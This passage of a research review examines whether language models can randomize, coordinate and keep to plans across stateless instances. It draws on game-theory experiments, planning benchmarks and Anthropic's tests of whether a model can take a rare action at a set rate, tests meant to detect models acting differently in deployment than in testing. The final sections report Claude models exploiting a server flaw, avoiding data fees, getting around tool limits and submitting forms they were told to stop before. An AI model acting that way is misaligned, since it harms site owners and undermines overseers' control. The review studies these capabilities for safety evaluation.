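| Also all its earlier private reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Also short private notes, rewritten every turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| Also private notes, rewritten when the model chose | 50% | 72% | 12% | 78% |

Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve parts of the public conversation, scored between 0% and 14%. They had no record of the word because the model had never written it there.

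The last row of the table shows that giving a model a notebook is not enough. Qwen3 32B passed 92% of its games when the software made it update its notes every turn, but only 12% when it could choose whether to update them. Notes did not always work in a second task either, where the model played a patient with an undisclosed illness. Qwen3 32B scored 18% on that task even with compulsory notes, and without memory it often gave the illness away.

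On 25 November 2025, the researchers also tried Hangman on the public chat versions of GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three played without admitting that they had no stored word. The summary of Gemini 3's reasoning showed that it first chose "galaxy" but, when asked about the letter A, took the word to be "jungle" and answered that there was no A. More capable models have appeared since this informal demonstration, but they would still have no record of their chosen word in software that discards their private reasoning after each turn.

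Unlike a Hangman word, however, a strategy is often not arbitrary. If one plan is clearly the best, instances that reason well enough can all work it out from the task description without memory. Better reasoning could therefore solve much of the problem of agreeing on a plan. It helps less when several plans are equally good, and it doesn't help the driver work out which exit he has reached.

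## Can language models choose a random mix of actions and keep to it?

The absent-minded driver and the hundred sensors both require a mixed strategy. A player can choose the wrong probabilities, or choose the right ones but fail to act at random. Foster measured these two steps separately.

### The game and its equilibrium

In ordinary matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (2024) explains that the solution is for each player to choose heads half the time. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

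Foster used a lopsided version from a 2001 study by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. With a base prize of $10, they earn:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $10k, Column $10 | Row $10, Column $20 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row $10, Column $20 | Row $20, Column $10 |

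The multiplier k is 2, 4 or 8, so Row's prize in the top-left corner is $20, $40 or $80.

In equilibrium, each player's mix has to make the other's two actions equally good. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column earns on average

10p + 20(1 − p) from Left and 20p + 10(1 − p) from Right,

and these are equal only when p = 1/2. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row earns on average

10kq + 10(1 − q) from Top and 10q + 20(1 − q) from Bottom,

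and these are equal when kq = 1, so q = 1/k.

A bigger prize for Row therefore changes how Column should play but leaves Row's own mix at 50/50. People tend to get this wrong. In Goeree and Holt's experiment, 96% of Row players chose Top when k was 8. A Column player who expects this can earn nearly $20 per game by always playing Right, compared with $15 in equilibrium.

Foster gave the game to three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Each prompt started a fresh conversation, described the choice as a one-off, and did not mention equilibrium or tell the model to randomize. Language models often favour certain letters or whichever option comes first, so Foster varied the letters that named the actions and the order in which he listed them. For each role and each value of k,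 each commercial model made 360 decisions and each open-weight model made 1,440.

### Computing the mix, then playing one side

When k was 8 and the models reasoned before answering but had no random-number tool, they played Top in 95% to 99.7% of their decisions as Row, much like the human subjects. As Column, they should have played Left 12.5% of the time. Gemma and Haiku came fairly close, at 14.7% and 16.7%, but Gemini never played Left and Nemotron played it 46.9% of the time.

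Ignorance of the theory doesn't explain this. Foster read 68 of the replies in full. In all 16 from Gemma, all 12 from Qwen and 17 of the 20 from Haiku, the model worked out the equilibrium correctly, then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then wrote "But since I have to pick one" and played Top. Gemini's replies usually relied on inconsistent guesses about the opponent. As Row, it mostly judged that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it played Right because it expected Row to go for the large prize.

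A model can also average near the equilibrium without mixing at all. When k was 2, Gemma as Row chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 decisions. Foster had listed Top first in half of them, so Gemma chose Top exactly 50% of the time, which is the equilibrium share.

Against an opponent who mixes correctly, Top and Bottom earn Row the same on average, so an instance that plays once loses nothing by picking one without randomizing. But with k at 8, two instances of the same model with the same prompt chose the same action as Row in 90% to 99% of pairs, compared with 50% in equilibrium. Such agreement would help instances that need to follow one plan, but here it lets an opponent who has watched one instance learn how to beat the next. Foster estimated how much an opponent could gain by finding the best reply to half of a model's choices and testing it on the other half. Without the tool,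 that opponent earned between 16% and 56% more than in equilibrium, depending on the model.

### Keeping to a stated probability

In Foster's second task, which supplies the mix, the model chooses between two letters. He used nine stated probabilities, from 1/100 to 99/100.

Without the tool, the models that reasoned before answering nearly always chose the more likely letter. Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen did so every time the two probabilities were unequal. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 decisions, and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840. Qwen's average error rose from 9.1 percentage points when it answered immediately to 18.4 when it reasoned first. A hundred sensors running on such models would all stay silent, because silence is the more likely action for each. In a safety test that calls for a rare action at a set rate, such models would likewise almost never take that action.

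Earlier studies had found much the same. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a given probability, using 100 separate calls for each probability. When asked to answer "1" 49% of the time, the models answered "0" nearly every time. Raising the temperature, which adds randomness to a model's choice of words, made essentially no difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

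Yang and Zhang also tried a practical problem from genetics. A fragment of genetic sequence fits two genes equally well, and 1,000 earlier fragments have matched gene A and 1,500 have matched gene B. All five models they tested correctly worked out for themselves that they should assign such a fragment to A 40% of the time, but then almost never chose A.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a similar split in GPT-4o between describing a distribution and sampling from it. The model chose A in all 200 calls when told to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, although it gave the correct percentages when asked to describe the distribution in a single call. They tried six changes to the prompt and a written sampling procedure, but on average at least 43% of the answers would still have had to change to match the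 target. The written procedure failed partly because it required the model to think of a random number, and GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls that asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100.

The studies differ on how general the failure is. Yang and Zhang call it a general limitation of current models. But in Jang and colleagues' tests of newer models, GPT-5.4 chose the 70% option 77% of the time, and its most common number came up in only 11% of calls. The newer models had not solved the problem, though, since GPT-5.4 missed several other targets by a wide margin and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time. Luna, an even newer model, did worse in Foster's test than GPT-5.4 did on the 70% target. Part of the reason may be that Luna reasoned before answering, whereas Jang and colleagues asked for only the answer.

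Training models to follow instructions appears to cause much of the error. Jang and colleagues compared three small models with their base versions, which had not had this training. On five targets, the share of answers that would have had to change to match the target was about 20% for the base versions and between 34% and 54% after instruction training. In OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from each training stage, the error grew at every stage. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) supports this with random whole numbers, which became less uniform after instruction training in all 15 usable pairs of models.

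Jang and colleagues suggest that if training rewards the single best answer, a model does best by repeating it. The weakness would then result from how developers currently train models, and they might be able to remove it by changing that training. *Sample What You Say* (2026) tries this by training models to sample from the distributions they state.

### Having a random-number tool and leaving it alone

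In another version of both tasks, Foster offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The tool gave no advice about probabilities, and each model chose whether to use it and what to do with the number. For instance, a model can choose a letter with probability 1/3 by calling the tool and picking that letter if the number is below 1/3.

Errors in this table are average distances from the correct probability, in percentage points. The last column shows how much more an opponent could earn against a model that had the tool than in equilibrium.

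| Model | Stated mix, no tool | Stated mix, tool | Game, no tool | Game, tool | Opponent's extra earnings, tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.80 | 2.13 | 17.31 | 2.22 | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.65 | 2.69 | 19.49 | 4.81 | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.50 | 3.00 | 17.08 | 12.04 | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.63 | 0.94 | 18.45 | 19.14 | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.37 | 1.37 | 22.23 | 8.46 | 3.9% |
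| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.74 | 1.04 | 25.19 | 5.43 | 13.7% |

When the mix was stated, the tool nearly solved the problem. Haiku's remaining error was 2.13 points, and even perfect randomizing would show an error of about 2.5 points over so few decisions. The models used the tool for nearly every decision and almost always converted the number to the correct letter.

In the game, several models often chose not to use the random-number tool. When k was 2, so that neither action stood out, Gemma used it in 98% of its decisions. When k was 4 or 8, Gemma used it in only 7%, and as Row it kept playing Top almost every time. Gemini used the tool in every decision at k = 2 but in only 38% at k = 8. These models seem to have used the tool mainly to break ties, and not when they had an argument for one action.

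Nemotron had a different problem. It used the tool in 94% of its decisions at the two higher values of k, so it was evidently mixing, but in the wrong proportions. As Column at k = 8, it played Left 30.6% of the time instead of the correct 12.5%. With a base prize of $10, an opponent who always played Top would earn about $31 per play, compared with about $19 in equilibrium. Nemotron was therefore the easiest model to exploit, although its error was the third smallest in the game.

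Haiku used the tool nearly every time and came close to equilibrium in both roles. An opponent's gains against Haiku and Luna were too small to distinguish from zero, but the samples for these models were smaller, and Foster could not rule out gains of 14% and 18%. So even with the tool, at most two of the six models chose their mix well.

A model may not need a ready-made tool to generate random numbers. According to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), sufficiently powerful models can produce fairly good ones by working through the steps of a pseudorandom generator, a formula that turns a starting number (the seed) into a random-looking sequence. This takes a lot of computation, and the model has to track its place in the sequence between calls. Stateless instances can't do that, so if they all started from the same seed, they would all produce the same number.

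### What a record of past choices changes

Foster also had each model make ten decisions in a row with the same stated probabilities, showing it a list of its earlier choices.

When the stated probability was 1/2, five of the six models used the record to reach rates between 49% and 55%, but they did so by alternating letters rather than choosing randomly. They switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, so anyone who saw one choice could usually predict the next. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas a fair coin would produce that result in only about 12 of 48.

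When the probability was 1/3, Gemma filled a quota, choosing the letter exactly three times in each of 44 of its 48 sequences. At unequal probabilities, the record barely affected the commercial models' choices. Haiku chose the less likely letter in 5 of 960 decisions, when it should have done so in about 166.

When Yang and Zhang asked for ten answers in one reply, each "1" with probability 15%, most of the models they tested gave exactly one "1" in the great majority of replies. Independent random answers would sometimes include no "1"s and sometimes three or four. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that larger models are surprisingly good at generating samples, in some cases matching the target more closely than a true random sampler does. Quota-filling may explain the apparent conflict, because a model that aimed for the expected number of each answer would match the target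 that closely. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) asks 11 models for samples both in one reply and in separate stateless calls, and the two methods give different results.

Alternating is especially harmful against an opponent. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four older models play 50 rounds of ordinary matching pennies against copies of themselves, with all earlier rounds visible. The prompt stated that the equilibrium was 50/50. The three larger models matched those frequencies almost perfectly by switching back and forth. Without randomness in the models' output, the two copies switched in step, and with two of the models the same player won all 50 rounds, even though both players matched the equilibrium frequencies exactly.

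Foster cites this work, under an earlier title, as showing that models end up playing one action almost every time in matching pennies. In the current version, only the smallest model, Llama-3-8B, drifts toward a single action. The larger models fail because their choices are too regular, as did the models Foster tested when they could see their past choices.

### Does the wording decide the strategy?

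Yang and Zhang found that models played the same game differently depending on how it was described, which a model that worked out its strategy from the payoffs would not do. In their version of lopsided matching pennies, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 switched from one action to the other as the payoffs changed, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 followed irregular patterns that were also wrong. In Foster's result for Row, by contrast, all six models favored the larger prize.

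Yang and Zhang then presented almost the same game as a business decision. A start-up chooses between a luxury product and an affordable one, and a dominant rival tries to match its choice to drive it out. The start-up earns $10 million if it alone chooses luxury, $15 million if it alone chooses affordable, and nothing if the choices match. Choosing luxury with 60% probability guarantees an average of $6 million whatever the rival does. In this version, the models were much less likely to look for such a mix. In one reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that the rival would expect the start-up to want the $15 million and block it, so the start-up should choose luxury. A rival that took this reasoning one step further would also choose luxury, leaving the start-up with nothing.

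Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed the familiar wording by generating 48 games with random payoffs and calling the actions Circle and Square. Twelve of these games had only a mixed equilibrium. With ordinary randomness in the output, none of the four models had an average result that met the researchers' threshold for closeness to that equilibrium in any of the twelve. Part of what looks like strategic skill in well-known games may therefore be recognition of the game.

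These tests are narrow, and the models are fairly modest. Foster's three commercial models are not their makers' strongest, and most of the models in the other studies are at least a generation older. Nearly all the games offer two actions and a few dollar amounts, and Foster used one basic wording for each task, changing only the letters and order. No opponent played against his models, so his estimates of their losses assume that an opponent had seen many of their choices and that the models would not adapt.

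His prompt also presented the game as a one-off, which makes picking a single action easier to defend. A stronger model told that an opponent had studied its other instances might use the random-number tool every time. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos gave their models a repeated game and told them to maximize their total earnings, but did not give them a random-number tool.

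## How much does a supplied plan help in ordinary work?

Matching pennies has only two actions, so it leaves little to plan. Puzzles, word problems and research need longer plans, and researchers have compared models' performance on them with and without a supplied plan. Depending on the task and the model, a supplied plan can raise the score a great deal, make no difference or lower it.

### A rule for stacking blocks

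Borro, Riddle and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Reasoning Gap*, made the clearest of these comparisons. They used BlocksWorld, a puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks, one block at a time, to match a goal. Their 50 puzzles had five or six blocks and took at least 16 to 18 actions. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, solved 30% of them unaided and 98% when given a strategy the researchers had written.

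This strategy's main rule was to lay all the blocks on the table and then build the goal tower. That often wastes moves, but it lets the model follow a routine instead of searching for a solution. With the strategy, o1-mini wrote less than half as much reasoning per puzzle.

The researchers also asked o1, a larger model, to write strategies for o1-mini. Although o1 solved 88% of the puzzles itself, o1-mini solved only 56%, 50% and 32% using o1's three strategies. A model can apparently solve most puzzles of a kind without being able to write a good general method for them. On its first try at puzzles with 18 or 19 blocks, o1-mini solved none without a strategy, none with the best of o1's strategies, and 70% with the handwritten one.

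The gap narrowed when o1-mini got more attempts. After up to four retries at each of the original puzzles it had failed, it had solved 68% without a strategy and 100% with the handwritten one, a gap of 32 points. Telling the model what had gone wrong made little difference, since repeating the question alone raised the unaided score to 62%. Retrying only helps if someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one, which is easy in BlocksWorld.

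Borro and colleagues then tested three other OpenAI models on 150 word problems about exponential growth. The table gives the share each model solved on its first attempt.

| Model | No strategy | Strategies written by o1 (average) | Handwritten strategy | Gap with handwritten strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2% | 22% | 28% | 26 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 56% | 81% | 90% | 34 points |
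| GPT-4o | 75% | 88% | 96% | 21 points |

The middle model gained the most. GPT-3.5 Turbo still failed most of the problems even with a good method, and GPT-4o had less room to improve. On these problems, o1's strategies were nearly as good as the handwritten one, so the advantage of a human plan depends heavily on the task.

### Strategies inferred from examples

*StrategyBench* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can work out a method from a few solved cases, as people often do. One model read three solved examples and wrote a general strategy, and another applied the strategy to new questions. All the models were small members of the Qwen3 family, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In the main comparison, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote the strategies and the 4-billion-parameter model applied them.

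The strategies alone had mixed effects. On logic questions, the second model scored 39% with a strategy, compared with 11% when it saw the examples instead and answered directly. On numerical questions, its score fell from 34% to 16%. When the model also reasoned step by step, adding a strategy raised its score in all six categories, by between 4 points on spatial questions and 17 on language questions. Even with a strategy, the small models still had to work through each question.

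Larger models wrote tidier strategies but not much better ones. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 18.5% with strategies from the smallest writer and 20.8% with those from the largest. The model applying the strategies mattered more. With strategies from the same writer, the 1.7-billion model scored 14.6%, the 4-billion model 20.9% and the 8-billion model 17.7%.

These scores can't fully separate planning from execution. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong answer may come from a bad strategy or from the model misapplying a good one. A handwritten strategy for each task, like the one for BlocksWorld, would help distinguish these cases.

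### When the algorithm does not help

A supplied plan can also make no difference. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models of early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg for temporary storage and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need at least 255. The models did well with few disks, began to fail at around 7 or 8, and almost always failed with more.

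The researchers then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. The models did no better and failed at about the same puzzle size. The same happened with Checker Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, because discovering a solution should take much more work than carrying one out. They concluded that the models were poor at following logical steps.

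The Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise, so the models may already have known the algorithm, in which case supplying it would not help. Shojaee and colleagues reply that Checker Jumping is less familiar and gave the same result. On either account, the models failed at execution, and the dispute is mostly about what that failure implies about their ability to reason.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the test penalized models for not writing out very long lists of moves. He asked several models for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The models succeeded at a very high rate, though he ran only a few trials. He also pointed out that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people share a small boat, had no solution.

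Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles in a revised version but rejected the argument about length. They noted that with 8 disks the first error typically came at around move 40, long before a model would run out of space. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, supported Shojaee and colleagues on this point. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to struggle at around 8 disks. But it reliably solved a river crossing with 100 pairs when the boat held four people, so it did not always fail on puzzles with long solutions.

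Lawsen's programs are the most useful result for separating the ability to come up with a strategy from the ability to execute it. The models had a complete strategy, recalled or devised, and could have a computer execute it. They can often do this in practical work, so puzzles without tools make execution look like a bigger obstacle than it usually is. Foster's random-number tool similarly fixed most of the execution errors, but several models still chose a poor strategy.

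### Following a plan for two thousand steps

Small models can fail at execution even in very short tasks. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models on Dynamic Tasks*, Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2025) had four open models play simple games move by move. The models could recite the seven-move solution to the Tower of Hanoi with three disks, but when they had to play it, they averaged 30 moves without finishing. In a follow-up test, 79% of the moves that Mistral Nemo 12B tried were illegal, compared with 70% for a program that moved at random.

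*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested execution alone by giving models the knowledge they needed and leaving them nothing to plan. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to a set of common words. At every turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in this test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

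A small error rate can ruin a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is then about

ln(s) / ln(p).

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and a model with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance of completing 693. An improvement that looks negligible on a short test can therefore make a task ten times as long feasible.

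In practice, the error rate also rose as the conversation got longer, and it rose further when the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. A model that sees its own mistakes tends to make more, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models did this too, but the Qwen3 models did not when they reasoned before answering. For models without such reasoning, removing the earlier turns from view reduced the problem. A fresh instance may therefore do better than one in a long conversation, provided someone gives it the correct total to start from.

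Models could also complete far more steps in a single reply when they reasoned before answering. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432 steps and GPT-5 completed 2,176, with at least 80% accuracy, whereas even the very large DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add up more than six numbers without reasoning first. The task is artificial, since real work offers many possible actions and often several correct plans, but these results suggest that execution had improved greatly by the second half of 2025.

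### Does the gap shrink as models improve?

Better execution can widen the gap between a model's success rates with and without a supplied plan. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and a model finds a workable plan half the time. If it has a 99% chance of getting each step right, it succeeds 37% of the time with a supplied plan and 18% without one, a gap of about 18 points. If its accuracy per step rises to 99.9% but its planning doesn't improve, the rates become 90% and 45%, and the gap grows to 45 points. If it also found a workable plan 95% of the time, the gap would shrink to less than 5 points.

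The word problems fit this pattern, with the largest gap for the middle model, but three models on one task are weak evidence. In BlocksWorld, o1 solved 88% of the smaller puzzles unaided, so even a perfect strategy could have added only 12 points. None of these studies tracks a single task across several generations of models up to late 2026. They do suggest that the gap on a given task eventually closes, and that a gap then appears on harder tasks, where models can follow a good plan but can't yet find one.

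A supplied plan might also make a strong model perform worse. Wong and colleagues tested this with instructions that made the models reflect on their past moves and, in one version, follow advice from a planner that looked ahead up to three moves. The models wrote the advice themselves, so the researchers supplied a procedure rather than a plan. The smallest model (8 billion parameters) gained 0.19 in planning skills on a scale from 0 to 1, while the largest (70 billion) lost about 0.15. However, each result is based on three runs, and for some results those runs ranged from the worst score to the best.

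The planner did the clearest harm in the simplest game, a choice between two slot machines, where a player only has to notice which one pays more. The median score of all four models fell when they had to use the planner. The added instructions kept prompting them to try the worse machine again after the better one was obvious.

GPT-4o, by contrast, gained 21 points from a handwritten strategy, so prescriptive advice does not always hurt a capable model. It probably hurts when the model has to follow advice that is worse than what it would have done on its own. This is another reason for red teams to let a model revise the plan it receives.

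### Research with a scoreboard

Research is a harder test of planning because nobody knows the best method in advance. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train unwanted behavior out of small language models. The ten kinds of behavior included deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). For each kind, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training the small model with it, received a score and tried again.

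The researchers compared the results with 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviors. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The people could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which were bound to score well by luck. The experiment therefore shows that agents can find good methods when they can try many, but not that a single idea from an agent is better than a single idea from a person.

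In a second, more direct comparison, the researchers started 30 runs from a human idea, which the agents had to try first but could later abandon. In another 30 runs, the agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either.

However, the unaided agents had plenty of indirect help, since every run began with a survey of published research. They adapted known strategies more than they invented new ones, and 98% of the methods for sycophancy built on the same published approach. When the researchers accepted only methods that another model rated sufficiently novel, the agents found less conventional ones without lowering their main scores. In a separate behavioral audit, the novel method did much better on one behavior and worse on another.

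Each attempt began in a fresh session, but the agent could read a file of what it had already tried and a forum where all five agents posted their results. Removing the forum reduced the agents' progress on sycophancy from 23% of the possible improvement to 17%, though this comparison used only one run with the forum and one without.

### Choosing before anyone has tried

Often there are too many plans to try, so someone has to judge them first. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models do this, using pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers chose the proposal they preferred in each pair and discussed their disagreements before giving final scores. The test kept only the 92 pairs for which they reported strong confidence in their judgments. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated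 77% for another experienced human.

Random guessing would score 50% on average, and on 92 pairs it would reach 60% or more about 4% of the time. Fable 5 was the best of several models, so its modest lead over guessing may be partly luck.

Experts may be wrong about which project would succeed, so agreement with them is an imperfect measure of good judgment. A commenter on the *TASTE* forum post also doubted that the judges had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. *IdeaTaste* (2026) addresses part of the first problem. It measures how well models anticipate the research people later pursue, though a proposal nobody pursued could still be good. But when experts compared such proposals without knowing who wrote them, they judged those from AI less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers equally far from the reference set.

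Some evidence points the other way. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a personal blog post, gives a second-hand account of an Anthropic study of real research sessions. Judges preferred the next step proposed by Claude Opus 4.7 to the human researcher's in 50% of cases, and the step proposed by a Claude Mythos model in 60%. If the account is accurate, models may choose well in the middle of a project, where earlier results narrow the options, and still be poor at comparing whole projects.

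In recent models, the gap in ability between devising plans and choosing among them seems wider than the gap between devising and executing them. Claude agents found methods that beat the experts' ideas when they could use a score to see which attempts had worked. Without a score, the best model could barely tell which proposals experts would prefer. When plans are easy to test, a model can make up for poor judgment by trying many of them, much as o1-mini made up for a missing strategy with retries.

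Business strategy may follow the same pattern. In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026) expect AI to enter the field where performance is easiest to measure, regardless of how deep the reasoning is. Performance can be hard to measure when a company decides whether to enter a new market, because it may get only one attempt and may wait years to learn whether it chose well.

Poor judgment is also harder to notice in such work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that research without a reliable test of success can look convincing yet contain critical errors that neither people nor AI agents detect. A model that does well on scored problems may therefore be much worse at unscored ones, and its users may not find out until they have acted on its advice.

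## What do frontier models do when nobody gives them a strategy?

Since 2025, Anthropic has tested whether its models can keep to a plan that spans separate conversations. In such a task, a model might have to take some harmless action in one conversation out of every hundred. Doing nothing looks reasonable in any single conversation, because it is the right choice 99 times out of 100. Checking the rate requires counting the actions over thousands of conversations, and a stateless instance has no access to that count. The skill matters for safety because a model has far fewer conversations in testing than it later has with the public.

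### A rare action, from Opus 4 to Mythos 5.1

The first results were poor. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 did very badly in the most realistic conditions. In September 2025, when the company released Claude Sonnet 4.5, none of the models it tested succeeded beyond 1,000 simulated uses. Longer simulated periods generally call for rarer actions, and small errors matter more when the target rate is low. A model that is off by one percentage point barely misses a target of 50%, but with a target of 1% it either acts twice as often as it should or never acts.

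A newer test measures whether a model can take one specified action, such as using a particular variable name in a program, at a low set rate. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (Serrano et al., 2026), which introduced the test, found that larger and newer models were generally better at it. Anthropic ran the test on Claude Mythos 5 and then, with the same settings, on Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The target rate was 1%, and there were five settings, each with 4,000 separate conversations.

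Every model took the action at least occasionally in the two settings that provided substantial help, but none did in the other three, where models had to find their own method. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the target in both assisted settings. Mythos 5.1, the newest model, fell short in both, and Anthropic attributed one shortfall to poor execution of a supplied procedure that Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 carried out well.

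In one of the three unaided settings, the model was told to think of a procedure, so the failures can't all have come from overlooking the need for one. The instructions in all three settings also included part of the strategy, since they named the action and the rate. A model given only a goal would have to choose the rate too, and in Foster's game most models chose their probabilities badly. The models therefore failed an easier version of the problem, which makes the zeros somewhat stronger evidence.

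The gap is an awkward measure here because the target rate is only 1%. A model that goes from never acting to hitting the target exactly has a gap of one percentage point, even though that point separates a model that can do the task from one that can't. By comparison, the handwritten strategy produced a gap of 68 points in BlocksWorld.

The results from 2025 and 2026 also don't form a clean trend. The later test's design dates from March 2026, so the earlier figures come from different tests, and success up to 1,000 simulated uses is a different measure from a count of actions in 4,000 conversations. The results show only that models did poorly each time. Only the 2026 results are precise enough for much arithmetic.

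### Forty actions expected, none observed

A model that hit the 1% target exactly would take the action about 40 times in 4,000 conversations, and chance would usually keep the count between 28 and 52. The probability of no actions at all would be 0.99⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 3 in a billion billion, so chance does not explain Mythos 5.1's count of zero.

But zero actions are compatible with any low enough rate. The upper limit of about 0.075% mentioned earlier is the rate r at which the chance of seeing no actions, (1 − r)⁴⁰⁰⁰, falls to 5%. That limit is about a thirteenth of the target rate. Pooling the three unaided settings lowers the limit to about 0.025% for the average rate across them. A model acting at the target rate would have acted about 120 times in those 12,000 conversations.

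Zero is the lowest possible score, called a floor score, and models with different true rates can all score zero if those rates are low enough. The table shows how often models with various true rates would score zero in a single setting.

| True rate | Actions expected in 4,000 conversations | Chance of scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | practically none |
| 0.1% | 4 | 2% |
| 0.05% | 2 | 14% |
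| 0.01% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 0.001% | 0.04 | 96% |

If one model acts at a rate of 0.001% and its successor at 0.01%, the successor is ten times closer to the target. But both would score zero about 64% of the time, and the developer would then see no progress. Anthropic would need about 30,000 conversations without an action to put an upper limit of 0.01% on a model's rate.

Anthropic's reviewers also found in the transcripts that Mythos 5.1, when told to think of a procedure, mostly either named a number without using a procedure to choose it, or reasoned that a 1% event is unlikely and did not act. The second response is similar to that of Foster's models, which nearly always picked the more likely letter. In about 1% of the conversations (roughly 40), Mythos 5.1 began to work out a method, but none of these conversations led to the action.

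We can't conclude from the count that the method was no good. Even if all 40 attempts had been sound, each would have led to the action only 1% of the time, so there would be a 67% chance of seeing no action from any of them. By the same reasoning, a model could use a sound method in up to 7.5% of its conversations and still be within the 95% limit.

The score could then change suddenly. If a later model used a workable method in half of its conversations, it would act about 20 times in 4,000, and a developer watching only the score would see it jump from zero to half the target. The share of conversations that contain a workable method would probably have been rising for some time. That share is the better number to track, as long as the model's written reasoning remains readable and reflects what it is doing.

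Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not meaningfully better at the task than earlier models. Nothing in the transcripts contradicts this, since 40 unsuccessful attempts are very weak evidence of skill. But the conclusion applies only to these instructions and this software, and a modest change in a model's tools, such as adding Foster's random-number tool, can matter more than a new generation of models.

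### Workarounds that nobody suggested

Models seem much more resourceful when they meet an obstacle in the middle of a task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. The company sorted the cases into four groups: exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, reaching restricted data, and getting around a limit in a browsing tool. It judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

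Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several cases. In one, Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public analysis tool when the tool returned an error. The model found a flaw in the university's server and used it to finish the calculation. In two others, Mythos 5 obtained public data without paying the usual fee, once during a test and once while working for an Anthropic researcher.

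In these cases, people supplied the goal and the model devised the means. Anthropic describes most of the behavior as persistence, because Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. A model that does this may not be pursuing any aim of its own, but without advice it has studied an unfamiliar system, found a way to get what it needed and carried it out. This is a small example of a model-devised strategy.

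Other cases in the same report involve hardly any strategy. One unreleased research model submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had accidentally closed it. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was supposed to stop before the final step, submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page.

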